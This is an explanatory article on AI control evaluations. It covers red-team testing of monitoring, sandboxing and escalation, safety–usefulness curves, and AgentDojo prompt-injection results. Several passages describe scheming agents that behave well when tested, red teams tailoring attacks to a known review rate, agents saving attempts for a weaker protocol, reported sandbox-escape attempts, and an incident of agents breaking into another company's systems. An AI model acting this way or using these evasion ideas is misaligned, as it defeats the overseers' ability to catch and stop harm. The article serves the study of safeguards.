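# Using AI control evaluations to compare monitoring, sandboxing and escalation

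## What is a control evaluation, and what does it compare?

A control evaluation tests the protections around an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor, a browser or company accounts. An agent can do damage with the same tools it uses for useful work. The evaluators assume that the agent is working against its operators, and they have testers act out that assumption as skilfully as they can. They measure how often the protections hold and how much ordinary work the agent still finishes under them. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, introduced the method in *AI Control* (2023).

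A control evaluation uses trajectories as its data. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps on one task, including the files it read, the commands it ran, the changes it made and, where operators can see it, the reasoning it wrote down. In a post about models that work on one task for a long time, OpenAI noted that each step can look acceptable by itself while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. Protections that check one action at a time can miss this kind of harm, so testers have to judge success or failure over the whole trajectory.

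### Protections versus inclinations

In a control evaluation, testers assume that a model intends to misbehave and test whether it would succeed. In a more familiar kind of safety test, they check whether a model is inclined to misbehave by putting it in a situation where misbehaviour would benefit it.

Both kinds of question appear in an assessment that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, agreed to carry out at OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will look at whether the models could covertly work against their developers, and then at whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it if they did. The blogger thezvi quotes the claims under assessment in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will check that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out,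 and that models have not attempted it during internal use, all of which concern inclination. It will also check that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. This is mostly a claim about protections, and it could be true of a model that fails every other check.

A protection's score always depends to some degree on the model it is applied to. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning, which makes it easier to monitor than a model that leaves the intention out.

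A control evaluation assumes the worst about an agent instead of relying on its good behaviour as evidence. The usual reason is scheming, which Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) describes as AI systems hiding their true capabilities and objectives while covertly pursuing misaligned goals. A scheming agent has every reason to behave well if it can tell that its inclinations are being tested, so good behaviour is weakest as evidence in the cases that worry people most.

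A control evaluation's result is conditional on an agent making harmful attempts. It gives the share of those attempts that would fail, but not how often the agent would make them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that protections defeat 90% of attempts. A company whose agent never makes an attempt suffers no harm, while a company whose agent makes one a day suffers a successful attack about every ten days. Both companies get the same test result.

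### The parts of a test

The testers begin with a set of ordinary tasks like those the agent does in real use, each with a way to check the answer. For a coding agent, the check might be a suite of automated tests that the finished code must pass.

The evaluators then define a harm precisely enough that anyone with the logs can tell whether it happened. For example, they might use "a customer record reaches a server outside the company", since "the agent misbehaves" is too vague to score.

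Two teams carry out a control evaluation. The blue team chooses and runs the protections, and it must commit to a protocol, a fixed rule for how the protections apply to the agent's work. Under one possible protocol, a monitor scores every trajectory, an engineer examines the most suspicious 2%, and the rest go through. The red team plays the agent's side and tries to cause the defined harm, usually knowing the protocol. This is deliberately harsh, because an agent that has worked inside a company for months may have learned a good deal about how the company checks its work, and it is risky to rely on a protocol that works only while it stays secret.

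A control evaluation produces a safety score and a usefulness score. The safety score is the share of harmful attempts that fail. The usefulness score is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes correctly while the protections run. In an invented example, the red team makes 200 attempts and 170 of them fail, for a safety score of 85%. The agent then does 500 ordinary tasks under the same protocol, with no red team involved, and gets 410 right, for a usefulness score of 82%. If it gets 450 right (90%) with no protections, the protocol lowers usefulness by eight percentage points.

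It is easy to raise the safety score or the usefulness score alone. A company that switches the agent off scores 100% for safety and zero for usefulness, while one that removes every protection gets the full 90% of useful work but has no defence left. The protocols worth comparing fall between these extremes, and ranking them requires deciding how much usefulness to give up for a given gain in safety.

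The safety score also depends heavily on the red team's skill, because clumsy attackers give the blue team a high score it hasn't earned. To get strong attackers, OpenAI says it uses teams of its own best models, which continually try to break out of the closed environments where it trains models by reaching the live internet, escaping security boundaries or contacting agents they should have no contact with. That supplies a red team and a set of defined harms, but a full control evaluation would also have to measure how much ordinary work is lost to the containment. OpenAI has acknowledged such losses without giving figures. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) says that meeting the company's new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

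### What monitoring, sandboxing and escalation do to an attempt

Each protection within a protocol is a layer, and the three layers under comparison act on a harmful attempt in different ways.

Monitoring uses an automated check, called a monitor, to read an agent's activity and flag what looks harmful. Sandboxing prevents a harmful attempt or limits the damage by running the agent in a closed computing environment that restricts what it can reach. Permission limits serve the same purpose by withholding a tool, an account or a type of action. Escalation passes a flagged case to a person or team with the power to stop the agent.

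An imaginary software company lets a coding agent fix bugs in its billing program. The agent can read the source code, run programs and propose changes. The company worries that customers' payment records could leak.

An agent assigned to correct the date format on invoices might request the entire customer table partway through the task. A monitor that reads the trajectory could flag the request because it has nothing to do with date formats. The customer records remain exposed until a person or program acts on that flag.

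Now suppose the agent had been working on a machine with no outside connection and a database of made-up customers. The attempt would fail even if nobody noticed it. A looser sandbox, such as one that lets the agent download code libraries from a single approved site, leaves fewer routes out but doesn't close them all. A permission limit might mean never giving the agent the password to the real database.

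Escalation starts when a flag goes to the engineer on call. She does a human audit, which means reading the trajectory and judging whether the request was harmful, and she can freeze the agent and cancel its credentials. Escalation doesn't help against an attempt that the monitor missed, and it helps little if the records were sent out before she started the audit.

A sandbox can stop an attempt on its own. Monitoring and escalation mostly work in sequence, and each is nearly useless without the other. The safety score therefore measures the whole protocol rather than any single layer. To measure how much one layer contributes, testers have to change that layer, hold the others fixed, and run the test again.

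OpenAI uses monitoring to trigger escalation. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a similar process for coding, in which an AI reviewer examines employees' sessions with Codex, the company's coding agent, at the end of each turn. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places human response after four automated stages.

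In August, OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A usefulness score that counts only correctly completed tasks would not include this overhead, so it could make monitoring look better than it is compared with a sandbox that visibly causes tasks to fail.

### OpenAI's four layers

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides its protections into four layers. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), sets them out as follows:

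- alignment, which means getting the model itself to behave as its developers intend;
- security and sandboxing, which restrict the files, tools and networks the model can touch;
- blocking safeguards, which judge users' requests and the model's actions and stop the dangerous ones;
- monitoring and response, which covers finding abnormal behaviour, investigating it and intervening where necessary.

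Of OpenAI's layers, only sandboxing corresponds directly to a layer of a control evaluation. OpenAI combines monitoring and escalation in one layer, so a single score for "monitoring and response" could not show whether the software or the people failed. A blocking safeguard is in effect a monitor that stops an action automatically, with no person involved. Alignment has no counterpart because a control evaluation assumes that alignment has failed.

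OpenAI changes how much it relies on each layer as a model moves from training to release. During research, it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring because, it says, "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes with restricted privileges, uses virtual machines to separate the work from the underlying computers, and cuts the cluster off from the internet at its outer edge. It also monitors them because it concluded from the July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems, that sandboxing alone is not enough.

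The next stage is internal deployment, when employees use the model for their work. The model can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI relies at this stage on alignment, classifiers (automated filters that sort dangerous requests and actions from harmless ones) and monitoring, especially of data leaving the company. After public release, OpenAI again relies on alignment and classifiers, and also on investigations after the fact, in which AI agents and human reviewers search across accounts for misuse and for misbehaviour by the model.

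Usefulness probably explains much of this shift. A model with no network connection cannot answer a Slack message or repair a live service, so when the work requires access, developers have to loosen the sandbox and rely more on other layers. A ranking of layers therefore applies to a particular stage of use. Testers running a control evaluation might well find that the sandbox prevents the most harm inside OpenAI's training clusters, but that the monitor prevents the most when employees use the model. By the time of release, OpenAI is relying on alignment, which a control evaluation deliberately leaves out, so at that stage the evaluation measures the safeguards that remain if alignment fails.

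### Three questions for the same scores

People use these scores to answer three different questions, and a test can resolve one without resolving the others. In an invented example, Protocol A for the billing agent scores 92% on safety and 80% on usefulness, while Protocol B scores 88% on safety and 86% on usefulness.

A developer would argue that a protocol is safe enough in a safety case, a type of document that aviation and nuclear power already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, has much the same definition and adds that evidence must support the argument. The context matters because it determines how much harm a successful attempt does. Under protocol A, 8% of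 attempts succeed, which may be tolerable if success means a broken test build but is surely intolerable if it means every customer's card number is exposed. To decide whether 8% is safe enough, the developer needs three things that a control evaluation doesn't provide: an estimate of how often the agent would try, an estimate of the damage from each success, and a standard for how much expected damage is acceptable.

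Developers have made little progress on this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and not internal or external deployment.

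**Which of two protocols is better?** This question is easier in one respect, because some errors cancel. A weak red team inflates the safety scores of both protocols, so their order may still be correct. It may be wrong if the red team was weak against sandboxes in particular and only one protocol has a sandbox. The company still has to decide how much useful work it would give up for four points of safety, because A is safer and B is more useful.

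**Which layer most deserves research?** The answer depends on each layer's marginal value, the reduction in expected harm from one more unit of effort on it. Suppose the red team makes 100 attempts against protocol A and eight succeed. The monitor missed six of those and flagged the other two, but the engineer got to them too late. Suppose also that half a year of work on monitoring would catch one more of the six, while half a year on faster escalation would stop both of the late cases. If the attempts are equally damaging, work on escalation would then prevent twice as much harm, even though monitoring accounts for three times as many failures. The red team's results show how many failures each layer accounts for, but estimating how much half a year of work would reduce them requires other evidence.

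## How does a safety–usefulness curve rank two protocols?

Most protocols have at least one setting that the operator can adjust, such as the percentage of an agent's trajectories that an engineer examines, starting with the most suspicious. Raising it from 2% to 10% lets her catch more harmful attempts, but she will also delay or wrongly reject more good work. Each value of the setting gives one usefulness score and one safety score, which make one point on a graph with usefulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Testers can measure several values and join the points into a curve.

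OpenAI's monitoring system has several settings of this kind. According to NDTV Profit, the first stage is a lightweight classifier that tends to flag too much, and OpenAI also sends the next reviewer a random 5% of the activity the classifier doesn't flag. OpenAI is moving towards checking its largest training runs and its employees' coding sessions, which skip the first stage, at least every 30 minutes. Testers could vary the classifier's threshold, the 5% sampling rate or the 30-minute interval while holding the rest fixed, and each would trace a different curve.

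### Dominance and the frontier

Suppose that testers measure three new protocols for the billing agent, each at one setting. The scores are invented.

| Protocol | Usefulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.85 |

B dominates C, which means that B is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Someone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to run C, however they weigh safety against usefulness. (This treats the scores as exact. In a real test, a gap of five points could be luck.)

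Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is more useful and B is safer. Together they form the Pareto frontier, the set of protocols that no other protocol on the list dominates. The frontier depends on which protocols the testers included, so a new protocol that scored 0.91 on both measures would replace A and B on it.

To choose between A and B, the company has to say how much usefulness it would trade for safety. The simplest way to write this down is

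value = usefulness − λ(1 − safety)

where 1 − safety is the share of harmful attempts that succeed, and λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the exchange rate. At λ = 0.5, the company would give up half a point of usefulness for one more point of safety. A is then worth 0.75 and B is worth 0.70, so A wins. At λ = 1, A is worth 0.60 and B 0.65, so B wins. The switch comes at λ = 0.75, because moving from A to B costs 15 points of usefulness and buys 20 points of safety, and 15/20 is 0.75. C trails B by 0.05 + 0.05λ, so it loses at every exchange rate.

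A company could set a minimum instead of an exchange rate, which can change the protocol it chooses. Suppose we add a protocol D that scores 0.80 on both measures. No protocol on the list dominates D, but no value of λ makes it the best, because A beats it whenever λ is below 1 and B beats it whenever λ is above 0.5. But if the company requires at least 0.80 on both measures, only D qualifies. OpenAI's procedure looks closer to a minimum. OpenAI says it evaluates, at each stage of a model's development, whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

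### What λ means and who chooses it

λ combines three quantities. Let v be the value of one correctly completed task, d the damage from one successful attempt, and p the number of harmful attempts per ordinary task. The company's average gain per task is then

v × usefulness − p × d × (1 − safety)

Dividing by v gives the value formula above, with λ = pd/v. The company should therefore use a higher λ if attempts are more frequent or more damaging, and a lower one if the agent's ordinary work is worth more. Using a single d is a simplification, because successful attempts differ in how much damage they do.

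Suppose a fixed bug is worth $100 and a leak of customer records costs $1 million. λ is 0.75 when the agent makes about one attempt per 13,000 tasks. Nobody is likely to know p that precisely. A company that puts p between one in a million and one in a thousand gets a λ between 0.01 and 10, which is too wide a range to rank A and B. If a leak costs $100 million, the same range for p gives a λ between 1 and 1,000, and B is better across the whole range. A very rough estimate of p can therefore be enough to rank the protocols, as long as the whole range falls on one side of the switching point.

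Testers can report the switching point, but they have no special authority to say which side of it the company is on. That judgement depends on values as well as facts, and the agent's work may benefit some people and put others at risk. The software company gets the fixed bugs, while its customers suffer most of the damage from a leak. If the company counts only its own fines and lost business in d, its λ will be too low from the customers' point of view. At OpenAI, staff who determine whether protections are sufficient may take their determinations to a Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. People in roles like these would have to choose λ or the minimum that replaces it.

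Organisations often make this choice without stating it. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, reports the same in health care, where decision makers often can't or won't state the ratio of benefits to harms behind a diagnostic threshold, or don't know that they have adopted one. An outsider can sometimes infer a limit on λ from the choice. A company that runs A when it could run B is acting as if λ were below 0.75. With the $100 task and the $1 million leak, that means acting as if the agent makes fewer than one attempt per 13,000 tasks, and the outsider can ask the company why it believes that.

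### The parallel with detection curves

The same kind of trade-off arises in signal detection theory for a single detector, such as a medical test or a fraud alarm. The detector gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases both the hit rate (the share of real cases that set off the alarm) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that do). A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate across all thresholds. Safety in a control evaluation corresponds roughly to the hit rate, and lost usefulness to the false alarm rate.

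*Better Decisions through Science*, by Swets, Dawes and Monahan, describes two ways to improve a diagnosis. One is to make the test more accurate, and the other is to increase what the paper calls its utility, by choosing a threshold that finds true cases without too many false alarms. On the graph, a more accurate test has a higher curve, while changing the threshold only moves the user along the same curve. The distinction matters for anyone using control evaluations to judge research. If a new version of a monitor scores five points higher on safety and four points lower on usefulness, the developers may have built a better monitor, or they may only have changed the old one's threshold. To tell which, they need a curve for each version rather than a single pair of scores.

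The exchange rate λ also has a counterpart in ROC analysis. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett draw straight lines across the ROC graph through points with equal expected cost. The slope of these lines, which is 1/λ in the notation used here, is the cost of a false alarm times the frequency of harmless cases, divided by the cost of a miss times the frequency of harmful ones. In their example, harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by five to one. The slope is 5 (λ = 0.2) if both errors cost the same, and 1/5 (λ = 5) if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm. The first company would therefore run A and the second would run B.

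Provost and Fawcett also explain why accuracy alone is useless for rare harms. If harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, a rule that labels every case harmless is 99.9% accurate but catches none of the harmful ones. Scoring safety and usefulness separately avoids this problem.

A safety–usefulness curve differs from an ROC curve in one way that makes it considerably more work to produce. Provost and Fawcett can compute a whole ROC curve in one pass through a set of scored test cases, because the cases stay the same at every threshold. A red team, however, adapts its attempts to the setting. If it knows that the engineer reads 2% of trajectories, it prepares attempts to survive a 2% review, and it might prepare quite different ones for 20%. Testers who reuse the old attempts at the new setting will tend to overstate its safety, so each point on the curve needs a fresh round of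 attempts.

### Crossing curves

Two protocols are easy to rank when one's curve lies above the other's everywhere, but the curves often cross. In the next invented example, the company can adjust either how tight a sandbox is or what share of the work engineers review. The table gives each protocol's safety score at the setting that produces a given usefulness score.

| Usefulness | Safety with the sandbox | Safety with review |
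|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The curves meet at both ends. In the top row the company has switched the agent off, and in the bottom row it has removed the protections, so safety comes only from the 20% of attempts that fail on their own. The curves also cross in between, at a usefulness of about 0.69 if straight lines join the measured points. The sandbox is safer below that level, and review is safer above it.

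The area under a whole curve can favor the wrong protocol, because it includes settings that a company would never use. The sandbox has the larger area, 0.78 compared with 0.75 for review. But if a company won't run an agent that finishes fewer than 75% of its tasks, review is the better choice. At usefulness levels between 0.75 and 0.90, review has an average safety of 0.57 and the sandbox only 0.48. The sandbox's larger area comes from settings below 0.75.

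ROC curves have the same problem. *The Dinegentropy of Diagnostic Tests* (2020) gives the usual rule that a larger area means a better test, provided the curves do not cross. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) points out that a curve can have the larger area even when its rival is better over almost the entire range of thresholds in use. He expects crossings to be common because researchers mostly compare classifiers that perform about equally well. In an earlier comparison he cites, one classifier dominated the rest on only one of ten datasets. Curves for successive versions of a monitor are likely to cross often too.

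Hand's main objection to the area would apply even if the curves didn't cross. He shows that, if users always pick the best threshold for their costs, ranking classifiers by area amounts to assuming a different spread of cost ratios for each classifier. But the relative cost of a miss and a false alarm depends on the problem, not on the detector. In the terms used here, ranking by area would be like valuing the sandbox at one λ and review at another. This objection is open to dispute, because the area can also be derived from assumptions that are the same for every classifier if thresholds needn't be optimal. The problem with crossing curves remains even if this objection fails.

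A better use of the two curves is to find the best setting of each protocol at a given λ and then compare those. In the example:

- below about 0.18, the company does best with no protections;
- from there up to 1, it should use review at a usefulness of 0.80;
- from 1 to 10, it should use the sandbox at 0.60;
- from 10 to 15, it should tighten the sandbox to 0.30;
- above 15, it should switch the agent off, because every other setting has a negative value.

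Combining the two protocols can also work better than using either alone. Provost and Fawcett find that a hybrid of several classifiers can sometimes outperform the best single one. Here the company could randomly assign half its tasks to the sandbox at a usefulness of 0.60 and half to review at 0.80. If harmful attempts are spread evenly over the tasks, the combination has a usefulness of 0.70 and a safety of 0.85, while either protocol alone would give a safety of about 0.78 at that usefulness. This works for detecting tumours or faulty parts, because random assignment spreads them evenly. But an agent that can tell which protocol it is under could save its attempts for the weaker one, which would reduce safety to 0.75.

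### Computing, delay and staff hours

A graph with two axes leaves out most of the resources a protocol needs, including computing. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated the computing overhead of monitoring at roughly 20%, but it says the figure varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. The overhead also depends on the settings. The later stages of OpenAI's system use more computing than the first, so a more sensitive first stage would presumably raise the overhead.

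The 20% is a share of the monitored computing, which may be much less than all of OpenAI's computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say how much of its computing it now monitors. If it monitored half, the overhead would be 10% of the total. The estimate gives a rough size for the overhead of one company's system, but it isn't suitable for another company's comparison of protocols for a different agent.

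Delay is harder to measure. After OpenAI decided in August that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have critical cyber capabilities, it moved the model's work into higher-security environments. A significant number of workloads had to wait while staff rebuilt them to the new standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the allocation of GPUs (the chips that run AI models) to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The fall doesn't measure lost work, because OpenAI put some of the chips to other uses. It also reflects the move itself, and a sandbox may cause much less delay once the company has built it. Still, a test that counts correct answers inside the finished sandbox would miss all of this delay.

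Staff hours can grow quickly with the review share. Suppose the billing agent produces 1,000 trajectories a day and an engineer needs 20 minutes to review each one. Reviewing 5% of them takes about 17 hours a day, or two full-time engineers. Reviewing 20% takes about 67 hours, or more than eight engineers. A small company couldn't staff reviews at 20%, though the safety score there may look excellent on the graph.

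### Comparison at equal cost

Counting the extra computing that a protocol needs can reverse a ranking. Suppose, using invented scores, that a monitor and a sandbox both have a safety of 0.85, but the monitor has a usefulness of 0.88 and the sandbox 0.80. The monitor dominates on the two-axis graph. But if the monitor adds 20% to the agent's computing, as in OpenAI's estimate, and the sandbox adds nothing, the sandbox could be the better choice.

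Now give both protocols the same computing budget, enough for 1,200 tasks without a monitor. The company can run 1,200 tasks in the sandbox and gets 960 right. With the monitor it can afford only 1,000 tasks and gets 880 right. The sandbox now produces more useful work, although it also exposes the company to more harm, because 1,200 tasks give the agent more chances than 1,000. Multiplying the value per task by the number of tasks takes care of both effects:

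sandbox: 1,200 × (0.80 − 0.15λ) = 960 − 180λ

monitor: 1,000 × (0.88 − 0.15λ) = 880 − 150λ

The sandbox ranks higher when λ is below about 2.7, and the monitor ranks higher above that. When the two were compared per task, the monitor ranked higher at every λ. The reversal depends on computing capacity being what limits how many bugs the company can fix. If the company has only 1,000 bugs to fix, the sandbox's spare capacity is worth only the money it saves.

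The same correction can reverse a ranking even when one protocol dominates another. B dominated C in the first example, but suppose B costs $5,000 a day in computing and engineers' time and C costs $2,000. The company could spend the $3,000 difference on improving C, for instance by adding engineers to clear wrongly blocked work sooner and read more of the suspicious trajectories. If C then scored 0.78 on usefulness and 0.91 on safety, it would dominate B. But the extra money might not help if C's weakness is its design rather than its staffing. The testers can find out only by setting a budget, letting the blue team spend all of it on each protocol in turn, and running the red team against the results. They may also need to repeat this at several budgets, since the best protocol at $2,000 a day may not be the best at $5,000.

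## How can a sandbox or a permission limit be scored?

Testers can score a monitor on recorded trajectories, some harmful and some ordinary, by counting how many of each it flags. They can then test new versions of the monitor on the same recordings.

This doesn't work for a sandbox, because a sandbox changes what the agent can do. If the billing agent has no outside connection, no trajectory will contain an upload of customer records, so there is nothing to flag and no hit rate to compute. The sandbox also affects ordinary tasks. An agent that can't look up documentation online works differently from the first step, and it may finish the task another way or give up. The testers therefore have to rerun both the attempts and the ordinary tasks inside the sandbox.

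Testers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. For example, a red team might prepare 100 attempts, 40 of which need the internet, before the company cuts the connection. If the testers count those 40 as failures, the safety score rises. If they let the red team replace them with 40 attempts that work offline, the score may hardly move, even though the new attempts might do far less damage. The red team should normally get to replace them, as it does when any other setting changes. But then much of the sandbox's benefit comes from limiting the damage a successful attempt can do, which the safety score doesn't measure.

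Testers can represent a sandbox or a permission limit in at least four ways: as a fixed background condition, a set of removed actions, a barrier that holds with some probability, or a cap on the size of the harm.

### A fixed background condition

The simplest approach is to run every protocol in the same sandbox and compare only the monitors and the escalation. This gives a clean comparison of monitors, but it doesn't measure how much the sandbox helps. The monitor results can also be misleading, because a monitor that is very good at spotting uploads will look excellent in a sandbox with internet access and nearly useless in one without it.

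*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measures the effect of the sandbox alone in a system that places several checks between an agent and sensitive operations. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent could execute operations directly, and 7.7% of the time under the full system. Two variants differed only in the operating-system sandbox, and attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time without it and 7.7% with it.

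How much credit the sandbox gets depends on the calculation. The other checks removed about 68 percentage points and the sandbox removed 23, so subtraction makes the other checks look three times as important. But the other checks let through roughly one attack in three, and the sandbox let through one in four of those that remained, so division makes the sandbox look slightly more effective. These three figures also don't show what the sandbox would have stopped by itself. It might have blocked many of the attacks credited to the other checks.

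### A set of removed actions

Testers can score a limit by listing everything the agent is able to do, crossing out what the limit forbids, and seeing which tasks and which harms require a forbidden action. For each forbidden action, they can then compare the tasks lost with the harms prevented. If 2 of 100 ordinary tasks require sending email outside the company, and 30 of 50 listed harms do too, blocking outside email looks worthwhile.

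The idea behind this is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with only the privileges necessary for the job. On a safety–usefulness graph, withdrawing a permission that no task needs raises safety or leaves it unchanged, without reducing usefulness. The hard choices are about permissions that some task does need. The billing company wants what Saltzer and Schroeder called confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release the data.

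Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program. A payroll program does one job, so its developers can list the permissions it needs. A language model can do many kinds of work, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes it as representing all possible programs at once. The permissions it needs therefore change with each request. Researchers can enforce fine-grained limits on agents that use separate, well-defined tools, but these methods don't suit some agents that operate a browser, a computer or a phone. The paper also describes writing the right policy for each task as an unsolved problem, though it still calls least privilege a necessary part of the defence.

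One shortcut is to let the model manage its own permissions, but models have done this badly in tests. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models in two modes of operation, with 500 attacks per model in each mode. On average, 90.55% of attacks in one mode and 79.05% in the other got the model to misuse its privileges. More capable models tended to do worse. Models can also be either too permissive or too strict. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, one model treated a bare request to execute something as authorisation and permitted every dangerous operation, while two others demanded confirmation even for legitimate deletions inside the workspace.

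Representing a limit as a list of removed actions treats small and large prevented harms alike. It also assumes that the list is complete and that the removed actions stay impossible. A list of single actions is easy to get wrong because permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tests permission limits on agents that hand work to one another, attributes four of the cases it analyses to a missing pair in its rules about combinations. Better enforcement wouldn't have fixed these cases, because the fault was in the policy.

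### A barrier that may fail

A real sandbox is software, and software has flaws, so testers can assign a probability that the sandbox will hold. This lets them measure the value of research on hardening. For example, reducing the failure rate from 2% to 1% halves the harm from sandbox failures. If the testers treated the blocked actions as impossible, they would give the same improvement no value.

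A sandbox that fails 2% of the time can carry very different risks, depending on whether its failures are independent. Suppose the agent makes 100 attempts to get out. If each attempt has its own 2% chance of success, the agent has an 87% chance of getting out at least once. If the 2% is instead the chance that the sandbox contains a flaw the agent can exploit at will, all 100 attempts succeed or none do, and the chance of any escape stays at 2%. The average number of escapes is two in both cases, but for a harm that can happen only once, such as the theft of a password, independent failures are more than 40 times as bad as a shared flaw.

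Real sandboxes probably lie in between, because a flaw stays until someone repairs it but the agent may need many tries to find it. A single probability also doesn't show how long a sandbox holds. One of OpenAI's models needed an hour to find a flaw in its sandbox, and even a barrier that eventually fails may hold long enough for someone to respond.

### A cap on the size of the harm

In August 2026, OpenAI described its security measures as limits on what AI systems "can access or affect". Testers can represent limits on access by removing actions from those available to the AI, but to measure limits on effects, they need to record how much damage each successful attempt does.

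Suppose a company can give its agent full internet access, access to an approved list of sites, or no internet access. Suppose also that the red team adapts so well that 20% of its attempts succeed under each setting.

| Internet access | Tasks completed out of 100 | Attempts that succeed | Loss per success | Expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 80 | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Approved list | 77 | 20% | 3 | 0.6 |
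| None | 68 | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |

The last column multiplies the chance of success by the loss per success. By this measure, the approved list prevents 70% of the expected loss and cutting the connection prevents 90%. The safety score doesn't reflect this benefit, because it is 80% in every row. On a graph of usefulness against safety, full access therefore dominates both limits, which give up 3 and 12 tasks without improving the safety score.

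Even with a stricter definition of harm, the yes-or-no ranking would depend on the loss threshold the testers chose. If they counted only losses above 5, both limits would score 100%, and cutting the connection would appear to sacrifice 9 more tasks than the approved list for no added safety. If they counted only losses above 2, the approved list would score 80% again.

To choose a setting, the company has to weigh these losses against the completed tasks. Suppose, as with the billing agent earlier, that a completed task is worth $100 and a successful attempt with full access costs $1 million, so that one unit of loss is $100,000. With p attempts per task, the average gain per task is:

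full access: $80 − $200,000p

approved list: $77 − $60,000p

no internet: $68 − $20,000p

Full access is best if the agent makes fewer than about one attempt per 47,000 tasks. The approved list is best from there up to about one per 4,400, and cutting the connection is best above that.

The example also suggests that a safety score would miss the value of research that makes a sandbox more useful but no safer. OpenAI has built what it calls an "offline world" for training its most advanced models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes it as indexed and cached web material that agents can use without touching live websites. Suppose a cached copy of the web let the billing agent complete 75 tasks instead of 68, with the loss per success still at 1. Cutting the connection would then be the best choice once attempts reached about one per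 20,000 tasks. The sandbox would be no safer, but harm would fall because more companies would have good reason to use it.

An average loss of 3 per successful attack could mean that every success causes a loss of 3, or that 99 in 100 cause no loss and the other causes a loss of 300. The difference matters to a company that one large loss would bankrupt. A limit on each action may not limit the total loss. An agent that can refund at most $50 at a time can still issue a thousand refunds, so the testers have to add up the loss over the whole trajectory. The red team should try to cause the largest expected loss it can, because a team that tries only to succeed often will pick small, easy harms.

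### Scores for tool limits on AgentDojo

Many published tests of limits on agents concern a different threat, called prompt injection. An agent that reads email or web pages may follow instructions that a stranger has planted there as if they came from its user. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests for this using 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, Slack, travel booking and banking. It pairs the tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. A program then checks the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

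Roughly half the attacks succeeded against an agent that used GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, with no added defence. Under a permission limit called a tool filter, the model picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside text and can't use any others. The tool filter cut attack success to 7.5%, and an automated detector that stopped the agent whenever it found planted instructions cut it to 8%.

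The filter and the detector were about equally safe, but the agent was much more useful with the filter. Under attack, it completed 56% of its tasks safely with the filter, 21% with the detector and 50% with no defence. The detector did worse because it raised too many false alarms. A comparison on safety alone would have missed the difference in usefulness. The detector dated from 2024 and was tested at only one setting, so the result doesn't show that limits beat monitors in general.

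The tool filter did well largely because many of the tasks only require reading, such as summarising emails, while the attackers' goals require the agent to send or change something. In 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. A filter that only withholds tools can't prevent those attacks without also preventing the task.

The results also depend on the setting. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack tasks, where outsiders had written much of what the agent read. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs 13 models through all four of AgentDojo's settings with two routes of attack, to study whether comparisons of their security hold when conditions change.

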